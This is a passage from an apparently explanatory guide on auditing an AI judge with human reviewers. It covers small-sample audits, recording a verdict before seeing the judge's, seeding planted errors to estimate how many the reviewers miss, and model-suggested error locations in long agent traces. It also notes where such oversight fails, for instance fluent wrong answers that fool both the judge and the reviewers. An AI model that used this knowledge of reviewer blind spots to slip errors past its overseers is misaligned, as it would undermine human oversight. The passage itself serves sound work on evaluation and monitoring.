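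Small audits can give false reassurance, though. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed a model's verdicts on information taken from clinical trial plans. They upheld 35 of the 40 least confident verdicts and all 24 in a random sample of the rest. A useful confidence score should produce this kind of difference, but a sample of 24 is so small that the true error rate among the rest could still be almost 12%.

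### Judging before seeing the verdict

The adviser should record a verdict before seeing the judge's, much as a judge is required to commit to its own answer before comparing. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that recording a verdict first can reduce over-reliance. In the *EduPanel* study, experts rated first and were then shown scores, some of which had planted errors. Of the ratings they revised in those cases, only 17% moved towards the planted error. The study had no group that saw the scores first, so it cannot show how much the order mattered.

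Committing to a verdict first can also make people too slow to accept a correction. The developer could send disagreements to a second reviewer who has seen neither verdict, instead of asking the adviser to reconsider. This adds cost only for the disputed cases. Beginners can see the judge's quotations from the start, since those helped without causing over-reliance. The tax adviser might see this year's official guidance beside the answer, with no comment on whether they match.

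When traces are long, reviewers may need a model to suggest where the errors are. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), researchers labelled errors in failed search-agent traces that averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested where each trace had gone wrong, and people could correct or discard its suggestions. Reading every trace unaided would have been too slow, but reviewers who follow a model's suggestions may overlook errors elsewhere in the trace. To check for this, a team should have someone read a few traces without the suggestions and compare the errors found.

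### Planting errors and measuring again

Planted errors help a developer estimate how many mistakes a reviewer misses. If an adviser catches 80% of them and finds eight real wrong answers in 100, there were probably about ten, assuming real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones. The developer also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Ten planted errors a week are enough to notice a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, but exact rates take much longer to measure. If the adviser catches nine of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 26% to 66%.

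The developer should tell reviewers which planted errors they missed. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people need this kind of feedback to stop trusting a model that is often wrong. The developer also has to remove the planted answers from any data used to train models or measure accuracy.

Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. Dong and colleagues excluded any that required knowledge from outside the video, so their 44% doesn't include mistakes like the one about DNA replication. Choi and colleagues show how to correct a judge's measured error rates using reviewers' known error rates, but the correction assumes that, among right answers and among wrong ones, people and the judge make their mistakes independently. Wrong answers that fool both because they are fluent would violate that assumption.

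All these measurements go out of date. The developer could show the judge's evidence for a random half of the uncertain cases and hide it for the rest, repeating this every few months and whenever the judge, the assistant or the reviewers change. If reviewers are no more accurate with the evidence, it is only slowing them down, as every form of help did in Jain and colleagues' study. The developer should also check that reviewers are still more accurate than the judge on the cases they receive, and move the cut-off if they are not.

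For some work, reviewers may be less accurate than the judge at every level of confidence. Routing cannot help there, and blind verdicts and planted errors will only show the problem without fixing it. The team then needs a mechanical check, a better-qualified reviewer or a smaller question that the reviewer can answer. Checking whether a quotation supports one claim is easier than checking a whole argument. With a textbook page on cell division, the 12 teachers might have noticed that the video was wrong.
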